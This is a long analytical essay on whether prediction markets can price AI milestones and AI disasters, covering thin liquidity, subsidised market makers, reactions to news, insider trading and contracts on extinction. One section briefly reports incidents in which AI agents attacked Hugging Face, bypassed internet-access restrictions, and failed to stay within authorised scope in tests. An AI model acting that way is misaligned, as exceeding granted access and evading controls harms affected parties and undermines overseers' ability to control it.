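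TradeSports is an imperfect guide to AI contracts. Tetlock left out contracts with spreads above 10 points or almost no volume because he did not think they had well-established prices. He would have excluded some AI contracts for their spreads. Polymarket's AGI contract would have ranked among his most liquid by volume, since his top group began at 500 contracts with a total payout of $5,000. But those contracts were for events that ended the same day. When $78,000 of trading is spread over many months, there can be long periods in which nobody checks the price.

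### Longer contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket

Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, Asterisk found that those with more trading volume were more accurate on both Kalshi and Polymarket. It found no statistically significant relationship among shorter contracts, whether it measured accuracy 30 or 7 days before settlement.

The result for short contracts agrees with Tetlock's. The result for longer contracts is more relevant to AI timelines, and it supports giving less weight to thinly traded prices. But this doesn't necessarily mean that more trading would make a given contract more accurate. People may trade most on questions with plenty of news, and the news itself could improve the forecasts. The relationship also doesn't show how much trading is needed before a price can be trusted.

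Changes over time are similarly hard to interpret. The typical contract in Asterisk's "useful" categories had $81,000 in volume around the 2024 election and $42,000 in early 2026. Accuracy kept improving for a while after total volume stopped growing, then fell slightly, though the drop was not statistically significant. Asterisk suggests that some high-volume contracts attract people trading for entertainment, or a few people who each trade thousands of dollars.

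A large market can also be wrong because new money can't get in. In February 2021, Polymarket had contracts with more than $5 million in them, yet its prices implied a 6% chance that Donald Trump would be president again by 31 March. Buying No at 94 cents would have earned 6.4% in seven weeks, far more than traders would ordinarily need to compensate them for the wait. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes an attempt to place this bet. The app failed to send a security code, and a transfer through another exchange had not arrived after two days.

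### Twenty-four House races

Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House of Representatives districts six days before the 2024 election. People traded $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 per district. According to Crane and Strumpf, Kalshi's prices had a Brier score of 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 of someone who answers 50% every time. FiveThirtyEight's model, which relied heavily on polls, scored 0.192. Kalshi did better than the model in only four districts. A trader who bet on the model's forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked, before fees.

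In 19 Senate races, where people traded $10.1 million, Kalshi scored 0.090 and the model 0.094. Crane and Strumpf would expect this pattern if money attracts informed traders, but they acknowledge that the House sample is too small to distinguish the effect of low trading from a week of bad luck. One national surprise could have affected many of the 24 results. The contracts were also new, and their prices might have become more accurate with a few more weeks of trading.

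The contract on which party would control the House fits this pattern less well. People traded $424,000 on it, not far below the Senate average of about $530,000 per race, but FiveThirtyEight still did better, scoring 0.233 to Kalshi's 0.264 (lower is better). If volume were the main cause, this contract should have performed more like the Senate ones. However, it is only one contract, and the House contracts may all have suffered from the same mistake.

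Nobody has a comparable record of polls for forecasting AI milestones, so a thinly traded AI market could be as inaccurate as the House contracts and there could still be no better forecast available.

### Markets inside companies

Companies have run markets with far fewer traders than Kalshi's, and some have worked well. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a basic-materials company that appears as "Firm X" in the published version. The figures here come from an earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013).

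| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | Hand-picked staff |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades per market | 262 | 62 | 9 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Lottery for $100 gift cards | Published rankings |
| Squared error as a share of the experts' | 73% | 74% | 91–92% |

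The markets beat the experts at all three companies, even though traders could not lose money. The comparison at Ford is the most demanding, because the company employed people to forecast weekly car sales and used their forecasts to plan production. But it covers only six car models over 13 weeks, and the markets' advantage is not statistically significant (p = 0.104).

The experts at Google and Firm X had an easier task and may have put less effort into it. Google, for example, asked a product manager to divide the possible numbers of Gmail users into five ranges that seemed equally likely. Cowgill and Zitzewitz worked out the expert's forecast from those ranges and compared it with prices from the first 24 hours of trading.

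Ford also ran 48 markets on whether proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would appeal to focus groups. Their prices were about 11 percentage points too high on average, and features with mixed support among employees apparently never reached the required level of interest. Yet these markets averaged 125 trades each, compared with nine at Firm X, where prices were close to calibrated.

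The traders' knowledge probably mattered more than how often they traded. Firm X's staff mostly forecast published economic figures and commodity prices, which they followed for their work, while Ford's employees had to guess what strangers would think of a gadget. Contracts on AI catastrophe may be more like Ford's gadget markets, since traders have many opinions but few past cases to learn from.

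Google's traders were too optimistic about the company. On average, contracts on good outcomes were about 10 points more overpriced than neutral ones. The gap was about 24 points for contracts on whether projects would finish on time, which are the most similar to contracts on AI milestones. People with friends on a project tended to bet on its success, and recently hired employees were especially optimistic. After Google's share price rose by 2%, the bias grew by 3 or 4 points for a few days.

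The optimism faded over the two and a half years of the study. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that it was about 21 points at the start and had gone or slightly reversed by the end. Experienced traders bet against the optimists, and people who had done badly were more likely to stop trading. Most contracts settled at the end of the quarter, so traders got feedback to learn from far sooner than they would on an AGI contract.

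Managers did not always welcome accurate forecasts. At one Google meeting, an executive admitted that traders had correctly bet against a hiring goal that the company had missed for six quarters. The company then changed its plans and met the goal. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases in which senior managers at other companies shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. Managers at an AI company that let employees bet on its safety tests might be tempted to do the same.

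### A program that always quotes a price

Employees at Ford and Firm X traded with a program that always quoted a price, so they did not have to wait for someone to take the other side of a trade. The program used a method devised by Robin Hanson, who had also helped to design the Policy Analysis Market. A sponsor funds the program and accepts that it will probably lose some of the money. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) presents the method as a remedy for thin markets because it works even if only one person trades.

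Under the logarithmic version, a trader who buys Yes until its price rises from p0 to p1 pays

cost = b × ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p1))

Here b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. If Yes wins, her profit is b × ln(p1/p0).

Suppose b is $1,000, a contract on an AI disaster is at 5%, and a researcher thinks the chance is 15%. She can raise the price to 15% by buying about 1,210 Yes shares for $111, an average of 9.2 cents each. She makes $1,099 if the disaster happens and loses the $111 if it doesn't, so by her estimate her expected gain is $70. If she kept buying until the price reached 25%, her expected gain would fall to about $40, because the last shares would cost more than she thinks they are worth. So she does best to stop at 15%, at least if she ignores later trades and the cost of waiting for a payout.

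The sponsor's loss depends only on the starting and final prices. If other traders push the price up to 40% and back down to 15%, the program gains from some of them what it loses to the rest, so the sponsor pays the same amount as if the researcher had traded alone. This is why Hanson (2007) says in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a group of traders costs the sponsor no more than a single trader.

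The sponsor can lose at most b × ln(1/0.05), or about $3,000, if Yes wins, and b × ln(1/0.95), or $51, if No wins.

The program does little to help people who think a small risk is exaggerated. Someone who wants to lower the price from 5% to 1% has to pay $1,609 for No shares and makes only $41 if she is right. Although the program gives her someone to trade with, a return of about 0.6% a year on a four-year contract is too low to compensate her for tying up her money.

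A sponsor could avoid this by starting the price at 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% could then raise the price to that level for $41, and would make $1,609 if the disaster happened. The sponsor's largest possible loss would rise to about $4,600. Traders would pay much less to correct a starting price that is too low than one that is too high.

### How much money should the sponsor put in?

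The choice of b determines how far each trade moves the price. These figures are for a contract that starts at 5%:

| b | Cost of raising the price to 15% | Price after someone spends $100 on Yes | Sponsor's largest loss if Yes wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $11 | 65% | $300 |
| $1,000 | $111 | 14% | $2,996 |
| $10,000 | $1,112 | 5.9% | $29,957 |

If the liquidity parameter b is $100, one enthusiastic trader can make a remote disaster look likely for less than $100, but if b is $10,000, a small group of experts may not have enough money to correct a bad starting price.

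*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, 2017) divides the error in such a market into three parts. The first, sampling error, arises because each trader has imperfect information, and it shrinks as more people trade. If each person's estimate is typically off by 20 points and their mistakes are unrelated, the average of four estimates is off by about 10 points and the average of 100 by about 2. Changing b can't reduce this error, because the program adds no information.

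The other two parts are the bias the program introduces and the error that remains because the price is still moving. Reducing one tends to increase the other. A large b keeps the price close to where it started, since cautious traders stop buying before the price reaches their estimates. If b is small, each trade moves the price so much that it mostly reflects the last trader's estimate.

Devanur and colleagues call the choice of b "more (black) art than science". But they prove that, for separate yes-or-no questions under the logarithmic rule, traders who share a belief can move the price as far as one trader with their combined budget. Ten people with about $11 each could thus move it as far as the researcher with $111. A sponsor can therefore choose b by estimating how much money informed people will bring in total, without knowing how much each will bring.

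Corporate markets provide rough evidence of bias towards the starting price. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found a strong bias in Ford's car-feature markets, which all began at 50%. It was largest in the first 25 trades but never disappeared. Ford's sales markets and Firm X used the same software without a similar problem, probably in part because their organisers had chosen sensible starting prices. In a market on an AI disaster, the choice between starting at 0.1% and 5% could affect the price more than the trading that follows.

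A subsidy large enough to pay for serious research could cost the sponsor a lot. The expert who wanted $5,000 to find out whether a 12-cent contract was worth 20 cents would need the liquidity parameter b to be about $193,000. She would stake about $18,400 of her own money. If Yes won, the sponsor could lose up to $409,000 to her and any later traders. But if she was right that the probability was 20% and nobody else traded, the sponsor's average loss would be $5,000, the cost of her research.

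### Subsidised and play-money markets

*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes two large projects of this kind, both funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 300 users a month and 100 questions on foreign events open at a time. It paid its users, but not according to how well they forecast. SciCast, which had not yet opened when Hanson presented these figures, was to have about 3,000 users and 1,000 questions on science and technology. Both projects' figures work out to about three users per open question, few enough that an ordinary order book would often be empty.

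Evidence on subsidised markets that run for many years is scarce. Asterisk cites a 2025 paper in which Roulston and colleagues found that a prediction market forecast the 2024 Atlantic hurricane season more accurately than other methods. This is encouraging for a specialist subject, but a hurricane season lasts six months and forecasters have records of many earlier ones. Asterisk also found that climate and natural-disaster contracts on the commercial exchanges had attracted too few traders and no interest from the organisations that respond to disasters. A subsidy might attract more traders, but not interest from those organisations.

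There is no good comparison of play-money and real-money markets on AI. Asterisk wanted to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold and Metaculus, but the sites had too few questions in common. The early-2025 prices on AGI aren't comparable either, because the contracts had different resolution criteria. An exchange and a play-money site could run a fair test by listing a few dozen AI contracts with identical wording. The company markets give some reason to expect similar accuracy, since their traders had little or no money at stake and still beat the experts.

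Thin markets might also improve if AI systems kept the quotes up to date. A writer in Asterisk says that his company began trading with AI forecasters on a play-money market in January 2024 and did better than most of the human traders. He sells such forecasts, but models have become far more capable since then, and a program can check a neglected contract every hour at little cost. But programs built on the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so fifty of them could give a contract on AI catastrophe plenty of volume and depth while adding little more information than one.

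## How quickly does bad news reach the price?

A program that checks a contract every hour can react to bad news almost immediately, but the price may take days to settle at a new level. Anyone using a market as an early warning needs to know how long this takes and how much to trust the first move.

Which way the price should move depends on the contract. If an AI system escapes its developer's controls, the price of Yes should rise in a disaster contract but fall in a contract on the developer's next release.

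### Measuring promptness

Suppose a disaster contract costs 20 cents when a worrying report comes out. The price is 26 cents an hour later and 32 cents after a day, and from the third day it stays at 30. The price took three days to settle, with 60% of the final move in the first hour. It also overshot its final level by 2 cents, then fell back. If it had instead risen gradually from 26 to 30 cents, the first-hour share would still be 60%, but the later movement would be drift.

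These figures depend on what counts as the final level. If the contract eventually pays Yes and the final level is set at $1, the first hour would account for only 7.5% of the rise from 20 cents. That measure would make traders look slow even if they had responded correctly to a report that left the outcome in doubt.

Some of the move can also come before the news. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes a score for this, which *ForesightFlow* (2026) sets out in full:

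leakage = (price when the news breaks − opening price) / (settlement value − opening price)

A contract that opens at 20 cents, reaches 50 before the news breaks and then pays $1 scores 30/80, or 37.5%. You can't tell from the score who moved the price, because one insider, a group acting together, many people following a rumour or good guesswork could all produce the same number.

### Three shocks in the 2024 election

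In *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, Tsang and Yang (2026) used 3.65 million Polymarket trades to study how the price of a Trump victory responded to three events. The price rose by about 11 cents after his June debate with Joe Biden, but four hours after the debate began it was only 2 cents above its earlier level. It also rose by about 11 cents after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, and that rise lasted. When Biden withdrew from the race, people traded very heavily, but the price fell by at most 4 cents and then recovered half of that.

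A reader who saw only the first 11-cent jump could not have told the debate from the shooting. One way to tell them apart afterwards is the variance ratio, which compares price changes over half an hour with changes over five minutes:

variance ratio = variance of 30-minute changes / (6 × variance of 5-minute changes)

The ratio is about 1 if each price change is unrelated to the last, higher if prices keep moving the same way, and lower if they tend to reverse. It reached 1.84 in the hour after the shooting but never exceeded 0.49 in the hour after Biden withdrew. Tsang and Yang measure these changes in log odds, which also suits disaster contracts because a rise from 1 cent to 2 counts about the same as a rise from 50 cents to 67. Both roughly double the odds.

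They also used an index to measure how evenly buy and sell orders matched. If traders place $60,000 of orders to buy and $40,000 to sell in five minutes, the index is 1 − 20,000/100,000, or 0.8. It was highest around Biden's withdrawal, which suggests that traders had noticed the news but disagreed about whom it helped. Prices also already reflected some of the news, since Kamala Harris's price had been rising well before Biden withdrew.

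Tsang and Yang attribute much of the reversal after the debate to temporary pressure from one-sided orders. But traders may also have changed their minds as they realised during the evening that the Democrats could replace Biden with a stronger candidate. In that case the first jump was a reasonable response to what people knew at the time. The two explanations are hard to separate, even with a record of every trade in one of the busiest contracts ever listed.

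### When everyone reads the news and the price moves too little

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2015), in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, show that a price can react too little to news even if every trader reads it at once and interprets it in the same way. This requires only that traders start with different beliefs and have limited money, whereas the delay Diamond and Verrecchia described came from a lack of short sellers.

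Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility have $100 each. One gives an AI disaster a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%, so if they traded now, the price would be the average of their beliefs, 30 cents. Before they trade, a laboratory publishes test results that both consider four times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. Each trader multiplies her odds by four, so 10% becomes 31%, 50% becomes 80%, and the price is 55 cents. An observer who started at 30% and updated the same way would arrive at 63%.

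The price does not rise far enough because the news has made Yes shares more expensive. The worried trader's money buys fewer Yes shares at 55 cents than at 30, while the sceptic's money buys more No shares at 45 cents than at 70. The sceptic therefore gains influence over the price, even though the news is evidence against the sceptic's view.

Wider disagreement makes the shortfall larger. Ottaviani and Sørensen also have a simpler model in which traders stake everything they have, as in Manski's. If beliefs in this model are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the log odds of the price move only half as far as they should, so news that should move a price from 50 cents to 80 moves it only to 67. Opinion on AI catastrophe is slightly less scattered, but it is closer to this even spread than to opinion on most elections.

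The price then tends to drift in the same direction as more evidence arrives. Suppose a second report has a 75% chance of being alarming if the disaster is coming and a 25% chance if it isn't. The price will go from 55 cents to 79 if the report is alarming and to 29 if it is reassuring. The observer, who thinks the disaster is 63% likely, gives an alarming report a 57% chance, so she expects an average price of about 57 cents, 2 cents more than today. The worried trader expects a rise too, but she already holds as many Yes shares as she is willing to risk.

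Gil and Levitt found that betting prices responded incompletely to goals in the 2002 World Cup and tended to keep moving in the same direction. Croxson and Reade found no such drift during half-time in football matches. Ottaviani and Sørensen think the two findings may be compatible, because prices should not drift without new evidence and nobody is playing at half-time.

The result depends on when people trade. If the two traders had already traded at 30 cents, the news would have made the worried one richer, because she would have held more Yes shares. She would then have had more influence on the price, which would have risen all the way to 63 cents. So the price underreacts only if people bring new money to the market when the news arrives. That seems common. Tsang and Yang found a surge of first-time traders after the shooting and after Biden's withdrawal, and trading in Polymarket's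 nuclear contract jumped when war broke out.

In the simpler model, capping each trader's shares instead of her money would remove the underreaction, because a higher price would no longer reduce the number of shares a worried trader can buy.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also predict a later reversal, but their proof assumes that the observer starts at 50%, so we can infer little from it about events that most people consider unlikely.

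### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the best-documented case of an AI contract reacting to bad news, the contract tracked a company's value. On a Friday in late February 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first American firm to receive that label. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Ventuals perpetual future on Anthropic fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion after a day or two.

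The futures contract regained all of the $75 billion it had lost, but Polymarket's contract on a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and recovered only to 83%. Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that the news had little lasting effect on the markets therefore fits the futures contract better than Polymarket's. The two prices can both be right if traders became less sure of the valuation without lowering their average estimate. For example, if their estimates followed a bell curve centred on $550 billion, the chance of exceeding $500 billion would be 90% with a standard deviation of $39 billion and 83% with one of $52 billion.

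The recovery may have been a quick correction, because the order could be read in two ways. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That would have cut the company off from at least two of the cloud providers that run its models. Anthropic replied that the order affected only work on military contracts, and the lawyers who commented seemed to agree.

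The size of the moves fits this account fairly well. Prediction markets gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving in court, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that Anthropic would lose about 10% of its business under the mild reading. That makes the expected loss about 3% of the company's value, or $15 billion. The future initially fell almost 14%. At the same 28% chance, a fall that large would make sense only if the designation destroyed about half of the company's value. Traders who believed Hegseth on Friday and Anthropic on Saturday could therefore have sold and bought back without making a mistake either time.

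But noise in a thin market could also have caused this fall and recovery. A few large sell orders might have pushed the future down until the low price attracted buyers, and the platform might have closed the positions of traders whose collateral had run out. If the platform's reference price came from funding rounds or private share sales, it would hardly have moved over a weekend, and the funding payments would have pulled the future back up even if the news was truly bad.

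A timed record of the trades would help to decide between these explanations. If the future's price recovered just after Anthropic published its reply, that would suggest a correction. If it recovered earlier and on little volume, the sellers had probably run out. It would also help to know how many accounts sold, how much money was bid at $475 billion, and how large the funding payments were.

Both contracts fell, which is some evidence against a single careless seller, though traders on one platform may have copied those on the other. The falls seem more likely to have been a correction, since what people knew about the order changed enough to explain both. This is only a guess, because the published figures include neither times nor volumes.

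In early November, Polymarket showed only a 1.5% chance that Anthropic would go public at less than $1.25 trillion, so anyone who bought at $475 billion had chosen well. But the company's growth in the months after they bought is also weak evidence of whether traders had judged the Pentagon's order correctly.

### Three incidents without a price record

Three later events would be better tests, because they concerned the behaviour of AI systems rather than a company's dispute with the government. Nobody seems to have published a series of contract prices around any of them.

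In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. It isn't obvious which date to measure the price reaction from. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it, the attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Measuring from 16 July would make traders look slow to react to OpenAI's role, which OpenAI itself had not yet worked out.

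In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). There seems to be only one related price on record from the following weeks. On 10 October, Polymarket advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) calls this far too high for investors to ignore, because traders have real money at risk. But it doesn't report how much money or what would count as a pause. It also doesn't give the price before OpenAI's announcement, so the 40% could have followed a sharp rise or a fall.

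At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Polymarket had a market on almost exactly this question, *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?*, which in early September showed a 29% chance of a public release by 31 October and 74% by the end of the year. However, its total trading volume was $1, and nobody had traded the October contract, so the 29% reflected standing offers. If the October price fell to almost nothing on the day of the news, the reaction was prompt, but it may have been only one person updating her offers.

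### Trading by AI company staff

Employees may learn of a failed safety test or a launch date weeks before the public does, and prices don't always reflect what they know. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026, Kalshi's traders were almost certain OpenAI would release its next model, Astra, before October, but a contract on a model "called GPT-6 or greater" cost only 87 to 89 cents. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the next day. Anyone at the company who knew the name could have bought Yes at 89 cents and expected to make 11 cents a share within weeks.

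Some staff trade on what they know. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the company as saying its policies forbid this, but OpenAI did not name the employee or disclose the trades. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* mentions 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. In one case, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing suggests insider trading, but a public rumour could also have attracted new accounts.

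Other employers and the exchanges have begun to punish insiders. Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*). He had traded about $4,000 on contracts about MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success, and Pollard (2026) reports that his employer then fired him. In April, federal prosecutors brought the first US indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. They accused an army sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, of using classified information about the operation in Venezuela to make $409,881 on Polymarket.

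Nechepurenko cites work by Mitts and Ofir, who screened more than 210,000 account-contract pairs and put total anomalous profits on Polymarket at $143 million. This estimate is rough because their screen treats high profit as a sign of inside information, so it must include some traders who were merely lucky.

Gomez-Cram and colleagues tested for luck by replaying each account's trades 10,000 times with random choices between buying and selling. They classified 3.14% of accounts as skilled and found that these accounts' trades predicted later price changes. Luck alone could put about 5% of accounts past their threshold, so the count is weak evidence of skill. Stronger evidence is that 44% of the skilled accounts passed the test again on a separate set of events. The test can't distinguish inside information from good research, and it leaves out accounts that traded on fewer than ten events,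 which would usually exclude one-time insiders.

### Do insiders speed up prices or drive others away?

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Kalshi and Polymarket have courted people with inside information because insiders' bets serve as a signal. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but helps people who want accurate prices.

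Bad news can reach the price before it reaches the public, as it did in a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and other members bought No. The Yes price fell from about 70 cents to 30 before the contract resolved to No, so about 57% of its fall to zero came before the public knew the answer.

How quickly bad news reaches the price depends on how many insiders know it. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in standard models, a lone insider trades gradually to avoid revealing the information, while several insiders with the same information compete to trade on it and move the price quickly. A plan known to one executive might therefore reach the price more slowly than a test result known to a whole team.

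Some evidence suggests that informed trading makes prices more accurate. In a student thesis, *Informed Trading in Prediction Markets*, Delvecchio (2026) studied Kalshi contracts on whether people would say particular words. The longshot bias was much smaller in contracts with informed traders, though those traders may have chosen contracts that were easier to price.

The argument against letting insiders trade is that other traders must lose to them. Suppose a sceptic gives an AGI announcement a 5% chance while Yes costs 15 cents. She expects to gain 10 cents a share by buying No at 85 cents. Then a stranger offers to buy thousands of Yes shares from her, and she thinks such an offer is four times as likely if the announcement is coming. Her estimate rises to 17%, so the trade would now lose money on average. If she stays out for fear of such buyers, the price can remain at 15 cents even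 when no insider is trading.

Bartlett and Maureen O'Hara looked for this effect on Kalshi. They compared contracts about a single company or person, where insiders are likely, with contracts on broad measures such as inflation and share indices. Trades moved prices more in the single-name contracts, and almost all of that movement lasted, as one would expect if the traders had inside information.

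Yet market makers stayed. They earned 1.91 cents per single-name contract, compared with 0.82 cents per broad contract, because other traders overpaid for Yes. Single-name contracts priced at 40 to 49 cents resolved Yes only 37% of the time. The makers' gains from overoptimistic amateurs thus covered their losses to insiders.

Two of Bartlett and O'Hara's findings are less reassuring for AI milestones. Market makers earned $6.25 million on single-name contracts that settled No but lost $1.66 million on those that settled Yes. A trader who only sold Yes, as an AGI sceptic would, could have profited overall, but all of her worst losses would have come from contracts that settled Yes. The market makers could also spread their losses over thousands of contracts. Few people trade the AGI contracts, so there may not be enough careless buyers to cover an insider's winnings. Bartlett and O'Hara cite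 Hyun Song Shin's result that a bookmaker stops taking bets once insiders become common enough.

Kalshi bars anyone with access to private information about a contract's subject from trading that contract, while Polymarket mostly forbids trades that breach a duty to the source of the information. Bills in Congress differ in the same way. Both rules would cover an OpenAI employee who trades on confidential test results, but only Kalshi's would clearly have covered the fraternity, because Bezos's stepson may have been free to share the plans.

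Both rules block one way a laboratory's bad news could reach the price early. But an employee who finds something dangerous could still warn the public much faster by publishing it than by trading on it, and a chance to trade first would give her a reason to keep quiet until she had finished buying.

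## Can a market price a disaster after which nobody can collect?

A trader who learns early that an AI disaster has become more likely may have no reason to buy Yes shares. If the disaster kills her, ruins the exchange or leaves little to buy, the dollar her share pays will be worth less to her than a dollar today, and perhaps nothing.

Let v be what a dollar is worth to the winner after the disaster, relative to a dollar in a world where the disaster hasn't happened. If she puts the chance of the disaster at q, the most she should pay for a Yes share is about

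q × v

before any discount for the wait. When q is 10%, that is 10 cents if v is 1, 2 cents if v is 0.2, and nothing if v is 0.

A buyer might value a dollar promised after the disaster at 20 cents because she gives herself a 50% chance of surviving, gives the exchange a 50% chance of paying her if she does, and expects a dollar to buy four fifths of what it buys now. Readers can't tell these guesses from the price. If a contract that pays a dollar trades at 2 cents, buyers could see a 2% chance of disaster and value the payout at the full dollar, or see a 40% chance and value it at 5 cents.

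### Selling an extinction contract

Someone who buys No in a contract on human extinction loses her stake only if everybody dies, and in that case she would have lost her savings too. When she compares the share with a savings account, she can ignore extinction and treat No as a safe dollar. On a four-year contract, with money earning 4% a year elsewhere, she therefore sells Yes until its price falls to 14.5 cents, where the cost of locked money stops her. She does this whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. (A pessimist who would otherwise spend the money before the end is less willing to buy No, but that gives her no reason to buy Yes.)

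A trader who plans to hold until settlement has no financial reason to pay anything for Yes, or to buy No while Yes costs less than 14.5 cents. Within that range, the price depends on people betting as a joke, campaigners and people who hope to resell, so neither a price of 1 cent nor one of 12 cents shows how likely traders think extinction is.

Paying interest on positions helps with ordinary long contracts, but not here. At Kalshi's 3.25% rate, sellers would push the price down to about 3 cents, again regardless of how likely they thought the disaster was.

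### Disasters that people survive

Most disasters leave the winning traders alive and the exchanges open. For a contract on an AI accident that kills a thousand people, v is close to 1 for nearly every trader, and the contract can work like any other. For traders who lose a job or a house in the disaster, v can exceed 1 because they may value an extra dollar more than they did before, which is also why people buy insurance.

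Some disasters fall in between, because some traders expect to survive them and others don't. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* had attracted seven traders by March 2025 and stood at 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI may kill everyone, commented that everybody dies in most such cases, which leaves only the narrower case of half a billion deaths "without disrupting Manifold settlement". Someone with his view would put v close to 0 for this contract. Someone who imagines an engineered pandemic that spares most people might put it at 0.5, and would pay far more for the same share even if the two agreed about q.

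If all traders share the same v and would otherwise keep their money in savings, the price p settles where

p / (1 − p) = v × q / (1 − q)

again leaving out the discount for the wait. A reader who knew v could use this to work back from the price to the belief. An error in v hardly matters if the true figure lies between 0.8 and 1.2, but for a near-extinction it could be 0.3 or 0.01.

The formula also applies to AI milestones. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 but thinks its arrival would halve the value of her winnings, either because she might not live long afterwards or because everyone would be so rich that one more dollar would hardly matter. Her fair price for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030 is about 18 cents. The discount is less of a problem for contracts that pay on an announcement, since she could probably collect and spend the money within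 days, while life was still fairly normal.

### Paying the pessimist first

Since the pessimist's winnings would arrive too late, Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet that pays the pessimist first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is "nonaligned" (roughly, not under human control) has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

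Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans still live on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under human control to end the world. If Yudkowsky dies, his heir takes on the debt, provided the heir inherited more than $200 from him.

At a return of 2% a year after inflation, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years. The expected repayment is $200 × (1 − q), which equals $129 when the chance of doom is about 35%. Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance is higher, and Caplan gains if it is lower. For a return of r over T years, the break-even chance is

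q = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

The result depends heavily on r, the return the money could earn elsewhere. It is 50% if r is zero, 17% if r is 4%, and zero if r is 5.5%, because at that rate $100 would double by 2030 without a bet. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Yudkowsky also may not have put the chance above 35%. He wrote that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. Caplan had never lost a public bet, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, and Yudkowsky proposed this one so that Caplan's winning streak would work in the world's favour.

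Caplan did not make another bet on these terms for nine years. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Greg Colburn $250 up front in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. If the world survives, Caplan doubles his money in under four years, a real return of roughly 20% a year. If Colburn can earn 2% a year elsewhere, he breaks even at about a 46% chance of doom.

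A reader who commented on the 2017 bet described an older deal that depends less on timing. The reader gave Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the reader gains on average if the chance of both happening is above 1%.

In all these bets, the optimist has to trust the pessimist to pay. If Caplan thought there was only an 80% chance of repayment in a surviving world, the 2017 bet would be worth making only if he put the chance of doom below about 19%, rather than 35%. Another reader suggested that Yudkowsky's credit risk was linked to his belief in the danger, since someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for a debt that falls due afterwards.

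An exchange can't remove this risk by requiring full collateral, because Yudkowsky would have had to lock up $200 to receive $100. Reversed bets therefore remain private deals between people who trust each other, and a handful of such deals doesn't produce a market price.

Caplan has also made an AI bet in the usual direction. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he agrees to pay Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, $5,000 if the world economy has changed dramatically by the end of 2044, for better or worse. Both men expect the winner to be able to collect, but v still matters because $5,000 might mean little to Karnofsky after a feast, and he might struggle to get it after a famine.

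### The cheaper option of a loan

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan, since mortgages wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either. An earlier online discussion, *Betting on bad futures*, includes the general rule that people who expect the world to end soon should borrow and people who don't should lend.

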